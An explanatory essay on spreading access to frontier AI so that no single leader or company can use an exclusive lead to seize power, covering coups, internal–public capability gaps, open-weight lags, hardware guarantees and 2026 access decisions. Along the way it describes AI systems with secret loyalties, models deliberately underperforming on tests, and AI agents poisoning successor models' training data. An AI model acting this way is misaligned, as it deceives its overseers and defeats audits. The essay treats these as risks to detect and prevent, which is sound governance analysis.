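# Spreading Access to Powerful AI Widely to Preserve a Balance of Power

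## The proposal and the danger it is meant to prevent

A handful of companies build frontier AI, the most capable AI systems at a given time, and decide who may use it and on what terms. Some researchers propose that these companies share access with many independent people and institutions, so that no company leader, head of state or small group can use an exclusive lead in AI to dominate everyone else. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025) make the fullest case for this proposal in *AI-Enabled Coups*, a report from the research institute Forethought.

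They recommend sharing frontier capabilities "widely", which can mean two things. One is public availability, where anyone may use the system, perhaps for a fee. The other is access for several independent parties, such as outside auditors, government AI safety institutes and lawmakers from more than one party, but not the general public. Davidson and colleagues want public availability wherever it is safe. For capabilities that are dangerous in themselves, such as weapons research, they want several trusted parties to have access and to watch how the others use it. They most want to avoid one actor alone holding such a capability. People can easily misunderstand each other about this, because an open-source programmer would call a model closed if only five institutions could use it, while someone worried about coups would call the same model widely shared.

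Developers can also give access in different ways. Under hosted access, as with ChatGPT, the model stays on the developer's servers and users send it requests, so the developer can monitor users or cut them off. With open weights, the developer publishes the model's parameters, the numbers set by training, and anyone can download them and run or alter the model. Nobody can recall it afterwards, and the Centre for Future Generations warns in *Beyond the binary* that users can retrain such a model to get around its safeguards. In a defender-first release, the developer gives a model to selected defenders, such as the people who secure critical computer systems, some time before releasing it more widely. Hosted access fits either meaning of "widely", since a company can open its servers to everybody or to a dozen named institutions, whereas open weights are always available to the public.

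### Why rulers need other people

Seizing a country currently takes a lot of cooperation. In AXRP's *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*, a podcast interview from August 2025, Davidson described two ways to do this. In a military coup, officers take key buildings and radio stations and try to convince the rest of the armed forces that they have already won. Davidson drew on the political scientist Naunihal Singh, who argues that soldiers mostly want to avoid a bloodbath and end up on the winning side, so a minority can succeed if everyone expects it to. In an executive coup, a sitting leader removes checks and balances one at a time, such as by packing the courts with loyalists. Davidson's main example is Venezuela.

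Either way, the new rulers still need people to run the country. Soldiers can refuse to fire, officials can resign, workers can strike and employees can leak documents, so even dictators have to keep the support of enough of these people. Davidson mentioned a military regime in Ghana that became so unpopular across society that it handed power back to a more democratic government.

Davidson and colleagues worry that AI could end this dependence. Such AI would outperform top human experts in areas like weapons development, strategic planning, persuasion and hacking, and would control robots well enough to replace soldiers. In April 2025 they described these abilities as far beyond those of existing AI. They also expect these systems to be numerous. They start from an outside estimate that by 2030 the largest AI company will have enough computing power for about 10<sup>23</sup> operations per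 second, and divide it by estimates for a human brain, which run from 10<sup>13</sup> to 10<sup>17</sup>. If AI were as efficient as the brain, that would give a very rough range of one million to ten billion workers thinking at human speed, each available 8,760 hours a year, compared with the roughly 1,800 hours the average American works.

An AI-enabled coup is an illegitimate seizure of state power by one person or a small group, made possible by advanced AI. Davidson and colleagues name three things that would make one more likely:

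- **Singular loyalty** is an AI system's open obedience to one leader or small group, in place of the law or an institution. Military robots that follow a president's illegal orders would be an example.
- **Secret loyalty** is a hidden disposition, built into an AI system, to serve one person or group. A chief executive might have one generation of AI systems pass it on to the next, until the army unknowingly buys systems that carry it.
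- **Exclusive access** is a situation in which only a few people can use AI far stronger than anyone else has.

Sharing access most directly addresses the danger of exclusive access. Singular and secret loyalties become most dangerous once governments and armies use AI on a large scale, but exclusive access could be dangerous before then. A small group with sole use of far stronger AI could design autonomous weapons without employing engineers who might blow the whistle, or hack into an army's existing robots.

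It could also play politics better. Executive coups tend to involve years of manoeuvring, and Davidson pointed out on AXRP that Venezuela's eventual autocrat spent time in jail first. A leader who had powerful AI for strategy and propaganda, and could deny it to the opposition, would start with a large advantage. The same AI could also advise a head of state on how to get obedient systems into the army, or help an executive hide an AI system's secret loyalty from auditors with weaker tools.

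This whole argument rests on history and reasoning. Davidson and colleagues cite work showing that developers can already train models to conceal their aims, which is relevant to secret loyalties. But they cite no experiment testing whether one way of distributing access makes a seizure of power less likely than another, and a realistic one is hard to imagine. Their claim is about the means and opportunity for a coup, and they don't claim to know how many leaders would attempt one if they could.

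### How exclusive access could arise

Few companies have developed frontier AI. According to Davidson and colleagues, by April 2025 only Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI had ever topped the leaderboard for GPQA Diamond, a difficult science test. A year later, in *To unleash AI innovation, stop model providers from picking the winners*, Ramzanali and Wheeler (2026) still named Anthropic, OpenAI and Google as the dominant developers.

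Davidson and colleagues expect the group to shrink further, partly because of cost. They say frontier development costs are growing 2.5-fold a year, and cite an estimate that the largest training run would cost over a billion dollars by the start of 2027. Serving one more customer is cheap, and markets with high fixed costs and low marginal costs tend toward natural monopoly. AI that can do AI research could also speed up its own developer's progress, so the first company to automate that research might build a growing lead over the others.

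Governments could bring about the same result on purpose. A US congressional commission has called for a Manhattan Project for AI, and a government afraid of terrorists or rival states might merge the companies' work into one secure project. Davidson and colleagues think such a project could produce a lead of many years. Whoever got ahead could then try to keep the lead by buying more chips, lobbying for restrictions on competitors or even sabotaging them.

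The number of developers might grow instead, and Davidson and colleagues give several reasons why:

- In a dataset from the research group Epoch AI, the models with the highest training costs came from only four groups between 2000 and 2020, and from more than twenty after that.
- Catching up may be getting cheap. The Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 came close to the frontier with relatively little computing power.
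- Thieves may steal model weights, which would spread access whether or not the developer wanted it.
- Rising profits may draw more companies in.

They judge these reasons weaker overall and put them in a footnote, but catch-up probably deserves more weight. By their own figures, the computing power needed to reach a given level of performance falls by a factor of three each year, so poorer groups can often copy a frontier result within one or two years. The second update to the *International AI Safety Report* (2025) estimated that open-weight models lag the leading closed ones by less than a year. On those numbers, a lasting monopoly looks far from inevitable. How reassuring this is depends on how much a company can do with a lead of several months, and on what it has that outsiders cannot see.

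The internal–public gap is the difference in capability between the models a company uses itself and those it offers to the public. In the examples Davidson and colleagues collected, the gap lasted months. Anthropic developed Claude 3.5 Sonnet between January and March 2024 and released it in June. OpenAI demonstrated its o3 model in December 2024 and had still not released it the following April.

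By 2026 companies were withholding models for longer and more deliberately. In June, Transformer's *A Fable about the future of power* described how Anthropic's researchers were automating much of their work with two models, Fable and the stronger Mythos. The public could use only Fable, with safeguards that blocked frontier AI development and that Anthropic did not at first disclose. Anthropic said that it did not want foreign adversaries to erode America's advantage. In November, *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) cited more than two dozen sources who said that both companies had unreleased models far more powerful than their public ones, and that staff were debating whether to reserve future models for internal use.

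So the gap between companies and the public is real. There is less evidence for the other half of the prediction, that access will also narrow inside the companies until only a few leaders have it. In June, for example, ordinary researchers at Anthropic were using Mythos every day.

Davidson and colleagues give two reasons to think this will change. First, companies will have good reason to keep most employees away from the most dangerous capabilities, such as superhuman hacking, but those restrictions may not apply to the people at the top. A chief executive could demand unmonitored use in the name of productivity, or a head of state in the name of national security, and employees would find it hard to stop them. Second, a company only has to give its researchers the best models while it needs researchers. Once AI can do their jobs, a few executives could be left directing the whole AI workforce.

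Those executives would also decide who gets computing power, which can matter as much as who gets the model. The score of OpenAI's o1 on a mathematics competition rose from around 20% to around 80% when it could use more computing power to answer. Two people using the same model can therefore have very different capabilities.

Outsiders might not notice any of this. When Davidson and colleagues wrote, no rule required companies to publish what their internal models could do. A model with a secret loyalty could even deliberately do badly on tests to make its controllers look weaker than they were.

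### Where the idea came from

The worry predates the 2025 report. In *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment* (2023), Jeremy Howard of the AI research and teaching group fast.ai attacked proposals to license the development of powerful models. He argued that, as with a computer or a pen, nobody can guarantee that a general-purpose model will never do harm. A regulator who insists on safety will therefore end up letting people use only a narrow hosted service, not the model itself. The few with the full model can retrain it, study its insides and use it to build the next one, so they keep pulling ahead. Howard thought such groups could become more powerful than any state.

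Howard also argues that restrictions cannot work, because weights are just numbers that thieves can copy, and any large company could train its own model for about $100 million. This is in some tension with the essay's warning about concentrated power, since models that spread so easily should be hard to monopolize. Howard answers that they would spread to the rich and the unscrupulous, while everyone else would be stuck with the restricted service. The $100 million figure now looks too low, since Davidson and colleagues were expecting billion-dollar training runs two years later. Higher training costs weaken the claim that restrictions are futile, but they make the concentration of power look worse.

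Howard proposed open-source models, with regulation aimed at harmful uses. Davidson and colleagues agree with much of his diagnosis but would not publish everything. Others also propose a middle way. *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical* proposes that the public should know what the latest systems can do and that scientists should be able to study them, but that terrorists should not get the weights. Its author admits to having once taken concentration of power too lightly. Konwinski (2026), in *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution*, rejects "openness at all costs" and calls for a well-funded research commons instead.

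Rose Hadshar, who co-wrote the 2025 report, has since widened the argument in *Extreme power concentration*, a profile for the career advice organisation 80,000 Hours. Hadshar argues that power could also concentrate without a coup. Governments currently have a selfish reason to look after their citizens, who work and pay taxes. That reason would fade if AI companies supplied most of the revenue. People might also lose track of what is happening, because events move too fast or because their AI advisers favour the companies that built them. In the profile's fictional scenario, company executives are strong enough by 2035 to seize control of the council that runs American AI, but they see no need to because their AI systems already draft most of its proposals and evaluate the options.

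Much like the 2025 report, Hadshar recommends sharing the best capabilities widely when that is safe, and with several trusted actors, such as Congress and auditors, when it is not. In *New 80k problem profile*, a post introducing the piece, Hadshar warns against reading it as a consensus view. Researchers disagree about whether to worry more about deliberate power grabs or economic forces, and those who fear power grabs disagree about whether a company boss or a head of state is more likely to attempt one.

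In an interview with 80,000 Hours recorded in December 2025, Hadshar expected rich people to have much more computing power than others and to turn their money into AI labour more efficiently. If that is right, people would still be very unequal even if everyone had permission to use the same model, because some could afford to run a million copies and others only a few.

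## How shared access would check power, and where it can fail

If a president tried to stay in power illegally, and their staff had AI that outperforms the best human lawyers, strategists and hackers, a legislature with only human advisers or much weaker AI would probably fail to stop them. But Davidson and colleagues think that if everyone had such AI, a small group would still struggle to take over a country, because other people and institutions could keep that group in check. How well this works depends on what the legislature and its allies could do with the AI, how soon they would get it and whether they could keep it.

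### What a legislature could do with comparable AI

The president's AI might search the constitution and electoral law for weaknesses, such as an emergency power that no court has ever limited, and plan how to exploit them over several years. A legislature with comparable AI could run the same search and close the loophole, though it would still need the votes to do so. Its AI wouldn't need to be better than the president's, since it only has to find the same weaknesses in time. But if the president's party controls the chamber and wants the plan to succeed, good advice to its leaders won't stop it, so the opposition would need access too.

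The legislature would also need protection from hackers, who might read members' messages or cut off their communications on the decisive day. Its security staff could use comparable AI to find and fix flaws before the president's AI found them. Defending against hackers is harder than matching strategic advice, because an attacker may need only one flaw that the defenders missed. The president's hackers might attack the army's robots instead of the legislature's computers, so the people who secure military systems would need the same tools.

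Suppose the army plans to buy AI from a company whose chief executive is close to the president. Auditors could look for a secret loyalty by testing the AI in a huge range of situations, studying its internal activity and checking its training data. Davidson and colleagues worry that auditors will fail because their own AI is weaker than the developer's, or because the company won't show them the model's internals or training data, though they don't assume that secret loyalties are harder to detect than to create. Auditors therefore need strong AI of their own and access to the model's internals and training data, as well as permission to use the model. They also need to start early, while other AI systems might still detect the first attempt, because a secretly loyal generation of AI would pass the loyalty on to the next.

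The army could also buy from several developers and have their systems monitor each other. This only works if the suppliers are independent, and products with different names might all derive from one secretly loyal model. Davidson and colleagues also warn that a leading company with good enough hacking tools might make its rivals' models secretly loyal to itself.

### One project or several

The army can choose between suppliers only if several companies are still developing frontier AI. *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (Hadshar and Davidson, Forethought, 2024, updated March 2025) considers what would happen if the West merged its developers. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is roughly AI that can do most mental work as well as people can.

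Competing developers have a strong reason to sell better products sooner, to more people and for less money. If there were several developers, the legislature could buy AI close to the best available. A single project would not face this pressure, because it would have no competitors to lose customers to. Fewer outsiders would have the expertise to expose its malpractice, and there would be no rival companies to profit from exposing it. The project would also be closer to the government, because it would not have to share the president's attention with other developers.

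A government could try to imitate competition by letting many companies adapt the project's models and sell access to them, or by banning the project from political lobbying. Hadshar and Davidson think these safeguards would be less robust than real competition, because they would be "a matter of policy, not competitive survival" and so easier to reverse. A company with competitors risks losing customers if it stops selling its best model, but a single project would only need permission to stop, possibly from the same president the legislature is worried about.

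Merging the projects would also have benefits. It would end a race between Western companies that might lead them to neglect safety, and it would leave thieves fewer security systems to break into. Hadshar and Davidson doubt that these benefits would be large, because China might respond by speeding up its own work and trying harder to steal the model, and because regulation could restrain the race without a merger.

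Hadshar and Davidson's best guess is that centralising AI development in a single project is "probably net bad" because it concentrates power, but they are very uncertain. They could be wrong if governments can't secure several projects, or if regulation fails to slow the race. They also put the risk of catastrophe from misaligned AI, meaning AI with aims its developers didn't intend, at under 10%. Someone who thinks that risk is much higher could reasonably prefer a single project. Hadshar and Davidson think designing a project well matters more than whether there is one or several.

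The argument from competition also has a weak point, because a company can compete by using a model internally instead of selling it. Liberty (2026), in *Living One Model Ahead*, quotes Thibault Sottiaux, who leads OpenAI's coding product Codex. Sottiaux wrote in September that the Astra model was probably OpenAI's biggest competitive advantage while it wasn't generally available. It had raised productivity so much that OpenAI brought some of its plans forward by six months. If a model helps its developer that much, competition gives the company a reason to keep it private for longer.

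### How a delay of months could become one of years

Even a company that shares its models will usually share them late. At today's pace, a legislature could probably cope with AI that is four months out of date, but it might not if AI took over AI research and progress became much faster.

Davidson and colleagues cite an estimate, from work Davidson had not yet published, of a 40% chance that better software alone would produce three years of progress at the recent rate in the first four months after AI fully automated AI research. Progress would then be nine times faster, and a four-month delay in public access would leave the public three years behind by the earlier pace, about the difference between GPT-2 and ChatGPT. More or better chips would speed up progress further.

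How long the gap lasted would depend on whether and when rivals sped up too. Suppose a rival starts three months behind and stays at the old speed. After four months the leader has made 36 months of progress and the rival four, so the rival is now 35 months behind. If the rival instead goes through the same burst three months after the leader, it falls at most 27 months behind. If the leader then returns to the old speed, the rival is only three months behind again after another three months. The legislature would still have to survive the few months in which the leader had a large advantage.

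By their own estimate, such a burst is less likely than not. AI is already speeding up research, but the available numbers don't show a ninefold increase. According to Liberty, OpenAI's research organisation was using 3.1 days of work by AI agents for every human workday by mid-August 2026. That figure measures how much work the agents do, not how much faster research goes.

One solution is to limit the leader's advantage in capability instead of in time. Hadshar and Davidson suggest making the leader sell its competitors the weights of any model trained with ten times less effective computing power (computing power adjusted for better algorithms) than its best one. Together, the growth in spending and algorithmic efficiency described earlier increased effective computing power 7.5-fold a year, and chips were also improving, so a tenfold difference is roughly a year of progress at the 2025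 rate. If research ran nine times faster, the leader would gain that much in about six weeks and would have to sell the older model much sooner. The rule would adjust to the speed of research, as long as regulators could measure algorithmic improvements that the company wanted to hide. It would help competing developers directly, but it would help the legislature only if those competitors sold it access. Hadshar and Davidson also suggest making the leader offer cheap hosted access to models close to its best.

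### How far behind the public is

The open–closed gap is the difference between the best open-weight model and the best closed model available to the public. It is how far behind a legislature would be if it relied on models it could run on its own computers without any company's permission. The internal–public gap, between the best model inside a company and the best one available to the public, adds to this. An open-weight model that is three months behind the best public model is therefore even further behind the best internal one.

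#### The open–closed gap

In July 2026, the UK government's AI Security Institute measured how far open-weight models trail the best closed models at hacking. For *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, it gave models five attempts at each of 70 short tasks. The easiest tasks needed only a technical background, while the hardest would normally need someone with over ten years' experience in cybersecurity. GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from June, did about as well as the best closed models from February, which put it four months behind.

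AISI also had models attack simulated computer networks on their own. One attack has 32 steps, and AISI estimates it would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got about as far as a closed model released almost seven months earlier. This puts the overall gap at four to seven months, compared with six to ten months for open-weight models released between January and September 2025.

AISI considers the network results weaker evidence because it has fewer networks than short tasks. The networks also had no active defenders. The gap between open-weight and closed models may widen again. In April 2026, two closed models, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, made some of the biggest jumps in hacking ability that AISI had ever seen, and it doesn't know whether open-weight models will make similar jumps.

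Measures of general ability give similar numbers. Epoch AI found that open-weight models had been four months behind on average since January 2026. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) estimated the gap at 4.4 months, using data on the length of tasks that models can complete.

In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) measured each open-weight model's lag by finding when a public closed model had first reached its score. On December 3, the best open-weight model, the Chinese Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind. It had been 64 days behind when its weights came out on November 4, and the gap had grown by a day every day since. The best American open-weight model, Amazon Ergo, was 177 days behind. A US legislature that refused to use a Chinese model would therefore be almost six months behind instead of three.

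These results may make open models look better than they are. *How far behind are open models?*, a post on the forum LessWrong that analyzed 17 benchmarks, found a gap of four to six months on public tests and eight to ten on private ones. Developers can train on public tests, even by accident, so the private ones are probably a better guide. The gap also tends to close and reopen. The research firm SemiAnalysis found that earlier open models had fallen behind new closed ones just as they were catching up, but that DeepSeek V3 almost matched GPT-4o in December 2024.

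*Two AI Metrics Diverged* (Fogelson, Brown and colleagues, 2026) shows mathematically that whether the gap will eventually close depends on how one measures it. The paper compares a leading developer, whose spending on training grows exponentially, with one that has a fixed budget. Both benefit from better chips and algorithms, so the leader's effective computing power grows like b<sup>t</sup> and the follower's like a<sup>t</sup>, where b > a > 1.

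If a score has a maximum, such as 100% on a test, both developers approach the same limit and the gap shrinks to zero. If it has no maximum, the gap generally closes only if the score grows extremely slowly, more slowly than log log C, where C is effective computing power. Even a score that grows like log C leaves a gap of t(log b − log a), which grows without limit. Fogelson and colleagues give playing strength in games and the length of task a model can complete as examples of scores where the gap doesn't close.

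Performance at checking a bill for known kinds of loophole probably has a ceiling, so a cheap model might eventually do this for the legislature as well as an expensive one. Outmanoeuvring a president is more like a competitive game, so a cheap model might never be good enough. The result also assumes that everyone benefits equally from better algorithms. If the leader kept its discoveries secret, the follower would do worse.

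#### The internal–public gap

Outsiders can't measure this gap properly because they can't test the internal models, so they rely mostly on dates and leaks. *How useful is the information you get*, a post from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, notes that OpenAI finished the main training of GPT-4 about seven months before releasing it and kept o1 secret for ten months. It also says that competition had since led companies to release models fairly soon after finishing them.

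That no longer seems to be true of the strongest models. The sources who told Mills in November 2026 about far more powerful unreleased models also said that the companies were struggling to make them safe enough to release. Some of these models' abilities are already public. An Anthropic mathematician used an unreleased version of Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, which had been open for more than 150 years, and an unreleased OpenAI model helped to prove hundreds of other mathematical results. This is good evidence of a large gap in mathematics, but it doesn't show how many months ahead the unreleased models are, or that they are equally far ahead in political strategy.

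If companies kept their models internal and let outsiders use them only through products for areas such as science or business, as some people favor, the legislature would get only the help a company chose to sell. An Anthropic spokesperson told Mills that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe." *Anthropic & OpenAI should release their secret internal models*, by the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2026), proposes banning companies from using a model to build its successor until the public has had access to it for 90 days.

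### The same model with unequal computing power

Even if the legislature had the same model as the president, it might have only enough computing power to run far fewer copies. In *Anthropic & OpenAI will have most of the world's compute by 2028*, an interview from August 2026, SemiAnalysis founder Dylan Patel said that about a third of the computing power coming online that year was for OpenAI and Anthropic. They can outbid other buyers because they earn so much from that computing power. By Patel's figures, capacity costs $10–15 million per megawatt, and Anthropic's revenue had reached as much as $50 million per megawatt.

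How much this matters depends on the job. A legislature doesn't need a million copies of a model to read one bill. Testing a network isn't very expensive yet. AISI estimated that one long run on its simulated networks cost about $85 with a leading closed model and $46 with GLM-5.2, so a legislature could afford thousands of runs. But a president who wanted to search every computer system in the country for flaws, or send a different message to every voter, would benefit from far more copies. A right to use the model would therefore need to come with a budget for running it.

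### Access that someone can switch off

With hosted access, the president could pressure the company to cut the legislature off. Contracts with several companies would help, unless the president could pressure all of them. Open weights would prevent a cutoff, but the legislature's model would be months behind the leading ones, and criminals could download the same model.

*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) proposes a technical way to share AI between countries. Each AI chip would sit in a tamper-proof enclosure with a second processor that controls everything going in or out. A developer could then encrypt a model so that only particular chips in another country could run it. That country could use the model in private, and the developer couldn't take it back, but the country couldn't copy the model, change it or remove its safeguards.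 The paper calls this "irrevocable private black box access". If someone tried to break into the enclosure, it would erase the secret keys and could also destroy the chip.

It would be difficult to build. Petrie and colleagues are confident that some version is possible but expect early ones to be less secure. A thief might need to break into only one device to steal the model. The chips would also need security updates. One option is to make them stop working unless they get an update every three months or so, but then whoever approves the updates could switch the chips off. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) describes a version for international agreements that would require all or most participating states to sign each update.

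Aarne and Petrie also considered having the chips refuse to run a new model until its developer had shared it. This is hard to do without a trusted third party to hold the model, so they think states would more likely have to enforce sharing by other means. The leading state would be giving up a major advantage and might refuse.

The guarantee would also cover only the model the developer had already shared. If research sped up ninefold, that model could be years out of date within months. Because the recipient couldn't look inside the model, it would be harder to check for secret loyalties. A legislature would face a further problem that a foreign state wouldn't. Its chips would be in a country where the president commands the police and could send them to the data centre.

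## Which capabilities should go to whom

A legislature trying to stop a president from staying in power needs good legal and strategic advice and protection from hackers, but not the ability to design weapons. Davidson and colleagues therefore recommend sharing some capabilities more widely than others. They think companies can make most capabilities public with negligible risk, but single out a few that matter most for coups.

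| Capability | Who should have it | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Military research, such as weapons design | No wide sharing, but several government bodies oversee development and use | It is dangerous in itself, and one actor alone could use it to build an unbeatable force |
| Hacking | First the people who secure critical systems, especially in AI companies and the military, then others | Defenders can fix flaws before attackers find them |
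| AI research | The developer's employees and auditors | Nobody can then create a secret loyalty that the others have no means of detecting |
| Strategic advice | Usually everyone; if that is unsafe, the developer's employees and board, auditors, all political parties and foreign governments | It is useful to most people, and sharing it stops one actor from getting an overwhelming advantage |

A committee could oversee military AI without having it, by seeing which weapons the AI was designing and objecting, while being unable to design any itself. Davidson and colleagues also want rules to stop any single person from directing enough military AI to stage a coup.

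Defenders with hacking tools could also quietly exploit a flaw they had promised to fix. Davidson and colleagues suggest having several people oversee the work, so that more than one person knows about any important flaw, or having an AI system monitor the defenders until they have verifiably fixed it. Inside an AI company, Davidson and colleagues would not give these tools to executives or the staff who do the final stages of training, because those people are well placed to insert secret loyalties into the company's models.

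The last row includes foreign governments because they have a strong interest in preventing a takeover of the country with the best AI. Davidson and colleagues think that whoever seized that country might go on to dominate the rest of the world.

The scheme is harder to apply than the table suggests, because companies mostly build general models. A model that is good at finding loopholes in electoral law will probably also be good at finding them in software. The developer then has to sort requests and users, for instance by giving the public a version that refuses to hack and vetted defenders one that doesn't. This depends on classifiers, filters that detect dangerous requests. *Anthropic's next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Anthropic has paused the general release of new frontier models until its classifiers improve. The pause also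 delays public access to any better strategic advice those models can give, which the scheme would normally share with everyone.

### Why one holder is the worst number

Davidson and colleagues describe two risks that depend on who has a dangerous capability. The risk of proliferation, the spread of the capability to terrorists, hostile states or others who may misuse it, rises as more people get it. The risk of a coup is highest when exactly one actor has the capability, and falls when others have it too and can resist. For a capability like weapons design, the reasonable options are therefore to give it to several trusted parties or to nobody.

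Withholding a capability from everyone is safe only if the restriction holds. Suppose a company trains its model to refuse to hack military systems but keeps an unrestricted copy for research. If the chief executive can get hold of that copy, one person can use a capability that is officially available to nobody, which is the worst case.

Davidson and colleagues consider senior executives the most serious threat here. They suggest that companies log all use of unrestricted models, require several people to approve it, or avoid making such models. Even avoiding them might not be enough, because researchers often retrain models as part of their ordinary work, and retraining can remove a restriction. Davidson and colleagues say that this problem needs more research.

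Counting holders can also be misleading. Five officials whom the president can fire at will are closer to one holder than to five.

### Who chooses the trusted recipients

Davidson and colleagues want laws and government contracts to guarantee access for trusted parties such as auditors, AI safety institutes and lawmakers. Until a law or contract specifies who gets access, the developer decides.

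Most of these recipients depend on someone they are supposed to check. An auditor may depend on the developer for its next contract. Employees can blow the whistle, but the company can fire them, and might eventually replace them with AI. Opposition politicians don't answer to the president, but the company could still cut them off if it hosts the model. Foreign governments are more independent of both the company and the president, but they have their own interests, and few presidents would want to help them.

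A government safety institute usually answers to the executive. On The Cognitive Revolution's *AI:AM #3*, the economist Sam Hammond said that CAISI, the US government's centre for evaluating AI, had been barred from meetings and from publishing research while non-technical offices made the decisions. If an administration can silence its experts that easily, they are a poor check on the president, however good their access to the models.

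A recipient's access is more secure when more people must agree to revoke it. If one chief executive can cut off ten recipients, they can check that executive only for as long as the executive lets them. Davidson and colleagues suggest several ways to spread out these decisions, including strong independent boards and contracts that give both the company and the government a veto over especially dangerous projects. If there were a single national AI project, they suggest that the legislature could approve the appointment and removal of its leaders.

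### Access decisions in 2026

Anthropic came close to the recommended treatment of hacking in April 2026, with Claude Mythos Preview. The Information reported that Anthropic shared the model with select partners and did not open it to the public. Partners including Apple, Amazon's cloud business, Google and JPMorgan Chase got it for defensive work, and Anthropic's own staff and a small number of other customers could also use it. Everyone else had to wait, including other organisations with important systems. Anthropic chose who got access by its own criteria, since there was no agreed public standard for who should count as a defender.

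It was also unclear how long the public should wait. Anthropic said that defending the world's computer systems might take years, while AI would probably advance substantially within months.

The government soon took a larger role. Platformer's *The Trump administration's AI doomer moment* described reports in May that officials were considering a formal review of new models. The White House also blocked Anthropic from giving Mythos to more organisations. On its first day, the same administration had revoked a Biden order telling companies to test their models and share the results with the government before release.

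In June the US Commerce Department, part of the executive branch, used its export-control powers to restrict two newer Anthropic models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, after concerns that users could get around their safeguards. Export controls are aimed at foreigners, but Anthropic couldn't reliably tell which users were foreign, so it restricted access for everyone, including Americans. Hammond at first thought the order looked purely punitive, but later saw it as the first use of a 30-day review period under an executive order on cybersecurity.

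The law firm Paul Weiss noted that the government had acted after the models were released. This worked because Anthropic still controlled the servers, but it won't always work, especially with open models. The firm expected other developers to match Mythos anyway.

OpenAI first released GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners, also in June. The Information reported that Sam Altman, the company's chief executive, told staff that the federal government had asked for this and would be "approving access customer by customer". Altman hoped for a more general release afterwards.

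Of these decisions, letting the White House approve individual customers should most worry someone concerned about coups. A president who could approve every customer could deny access to the opposition party, a critical newspaper or a state government that was suing the administration. The restriction might be brief and officials might have good security reasons for it, but a later president could use the same procedure for other purposes. A comment on the LessWrong post *White House Will Ad Hoc Decide Who Can Individually Access* raised a more ordinary problem, that corrupt officials could demand bribes from companies seeking approval.

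In December, Anthropic and OpenAI restricted access to research findings rather than a model. Their AI had found weaknesses in cryptography, the mathematics that keeps messages and payments secure. The New York Times reported that the National Security Agency had asked both companies to pause this research and limit further work to a small team coordinating with the agency. Under pressure from the agency, the companies chose to restrict access to the findings. Their joint statement on December 5 announced the restriction but no pause. They had told the US government about the weaknesses, but did not give outside cryptographers or other countries the full results.

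Cryptographic weaknesses are an awkward case for a defender-first approach. The National Security Agency protects American systems but also breaks into foreign ones, so it has a reason to leave some flaws unfixed. The people who would have to replace weak cryptography work all over the world, and they can't prepare properly for a weakness they don't know about. The cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser argued for careful disclosure but against slowing the research, because nobody can assume that such discoveries will stay inside one country or a few labs.

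### Companies as gatekeepers

Konwinski objects to companies making these decisions at all. His example is Anthropic's policy of silently giving worse answers to users who seemed to be training competing AI systems. Anthropic reversed the policy after researchers complained, but Konwinski criticizes the company for having "assumed the decision was theirs to make". He accepts that many people who run these companies are thoughtful, but says good intentions are no substitute for a system of government.

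Konwinski also thinks closed access makes AI less safe. Medicine and aviation improved because outsiders could challenge assumptions and find mistakes, and he wants AI researchers to be able to do the same without joining one of a few secretive companies. His research commons would give them computing power and state-of-the-art models, paid for with public and philanthropic money. This goes further than the table, which gives AI research capabilities only to employees and auditors. He admits that the commons wouldn't match the budgets of the largest companies. It would also still need gatekeepers to decide which researchers to admit, though they wouldn't be selling a competing product.

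There is a practical case for letting companies decide, at least at first. The developer knows first what a new model can do, and in April 2026 Anthropic could restrict Mythos without waiting for a law. If Anthropic had waited for an agreed list of recipients, it might have had to choose between releasing the model to everybody and keeping it entirely to itself, which would have made access even more exclusive.

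David Wroe of the Australian Strategic Policy Institute defends gatekeeping on different grounds. In Open Forum's *Balance of terror*, he responds to Meta's head, Mark Zuckerberg, who had called for a "balance of power as the foundation of safety". Wroe doubts that billions of people with powerful AI would settle into a stable balance, and notes that Zuckerberg made an exception for biological threats. He argues that the alternative to open distribution is regulation by "accountable and elected governments", not control by companies.

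This is a reasonable answer to Konwinski's complaint about private companies, but it assumes the government will remain accountable. The people most concerned about coups worry that an elected leader will stop being accountable, and control over everyone else's AI would make that easier. Wroe's approach would be safer if a legislature set the criteria and courts could hear appeals from people refused access. The customer-by-customer approvals for GPT-5.6 instead leave the choice to the executive branch.

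### Releasing a model before it builds its successor

Restricting customers' access to a model can also leave its developer free to use it. *White House Will Ad Hoc Decide Who Can Individually Access GPT-5.6* pointed out that the government's approvals slowed OpenAI's release of GPT-5.6 but not its work on the next model. If AI keeps getting better at AI research, a company could use each model to build a stronger one, a process researchers call recursive self-improvement, while the public waited for the first.

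In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed a law to slow frontier AI development by making companies wait before using a significantly more capable model to improve the next one. BNN Bloomberg's *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* (2026) reported that Amodei recommended a wait of 60 to 90 days, while Anthropic adopted one of 14 days, which it may lengthen. Parekh's *AI* (2026) added that Anthropic's safety and security researchers can use the new model during those 14 days.

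Amodei's wait would not give outsiders access. Under Anthropic's current policies, its researchers could start using a new model to improve the next one on day 15, even if the public could not use it until classifiers improved. Patel's rule would prevent this by requiring that the public have the model for 90 days first.

Patel argues that if a model is too dangerous to release to the public, it is also too dangerous to use for developing the next model. If a company's monitoring can't catch the model helping someone make a biological weapon, Patel doesn't trust that monitoring to catch thousands of AI agents poisoning the next model's training data. The next model would have all the dangerous abilities of the current one, plus some new ones.

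Under the rule, a company could still take time after training to build safeguards before releasing a model, and the public version could refuse to do frontier AI research so that foreign rivals couldn't use it to catch up. In Patel's example, Anthropic could use Mythos for its own AI research only if Fable, the safeguarded version, was also available to the public.

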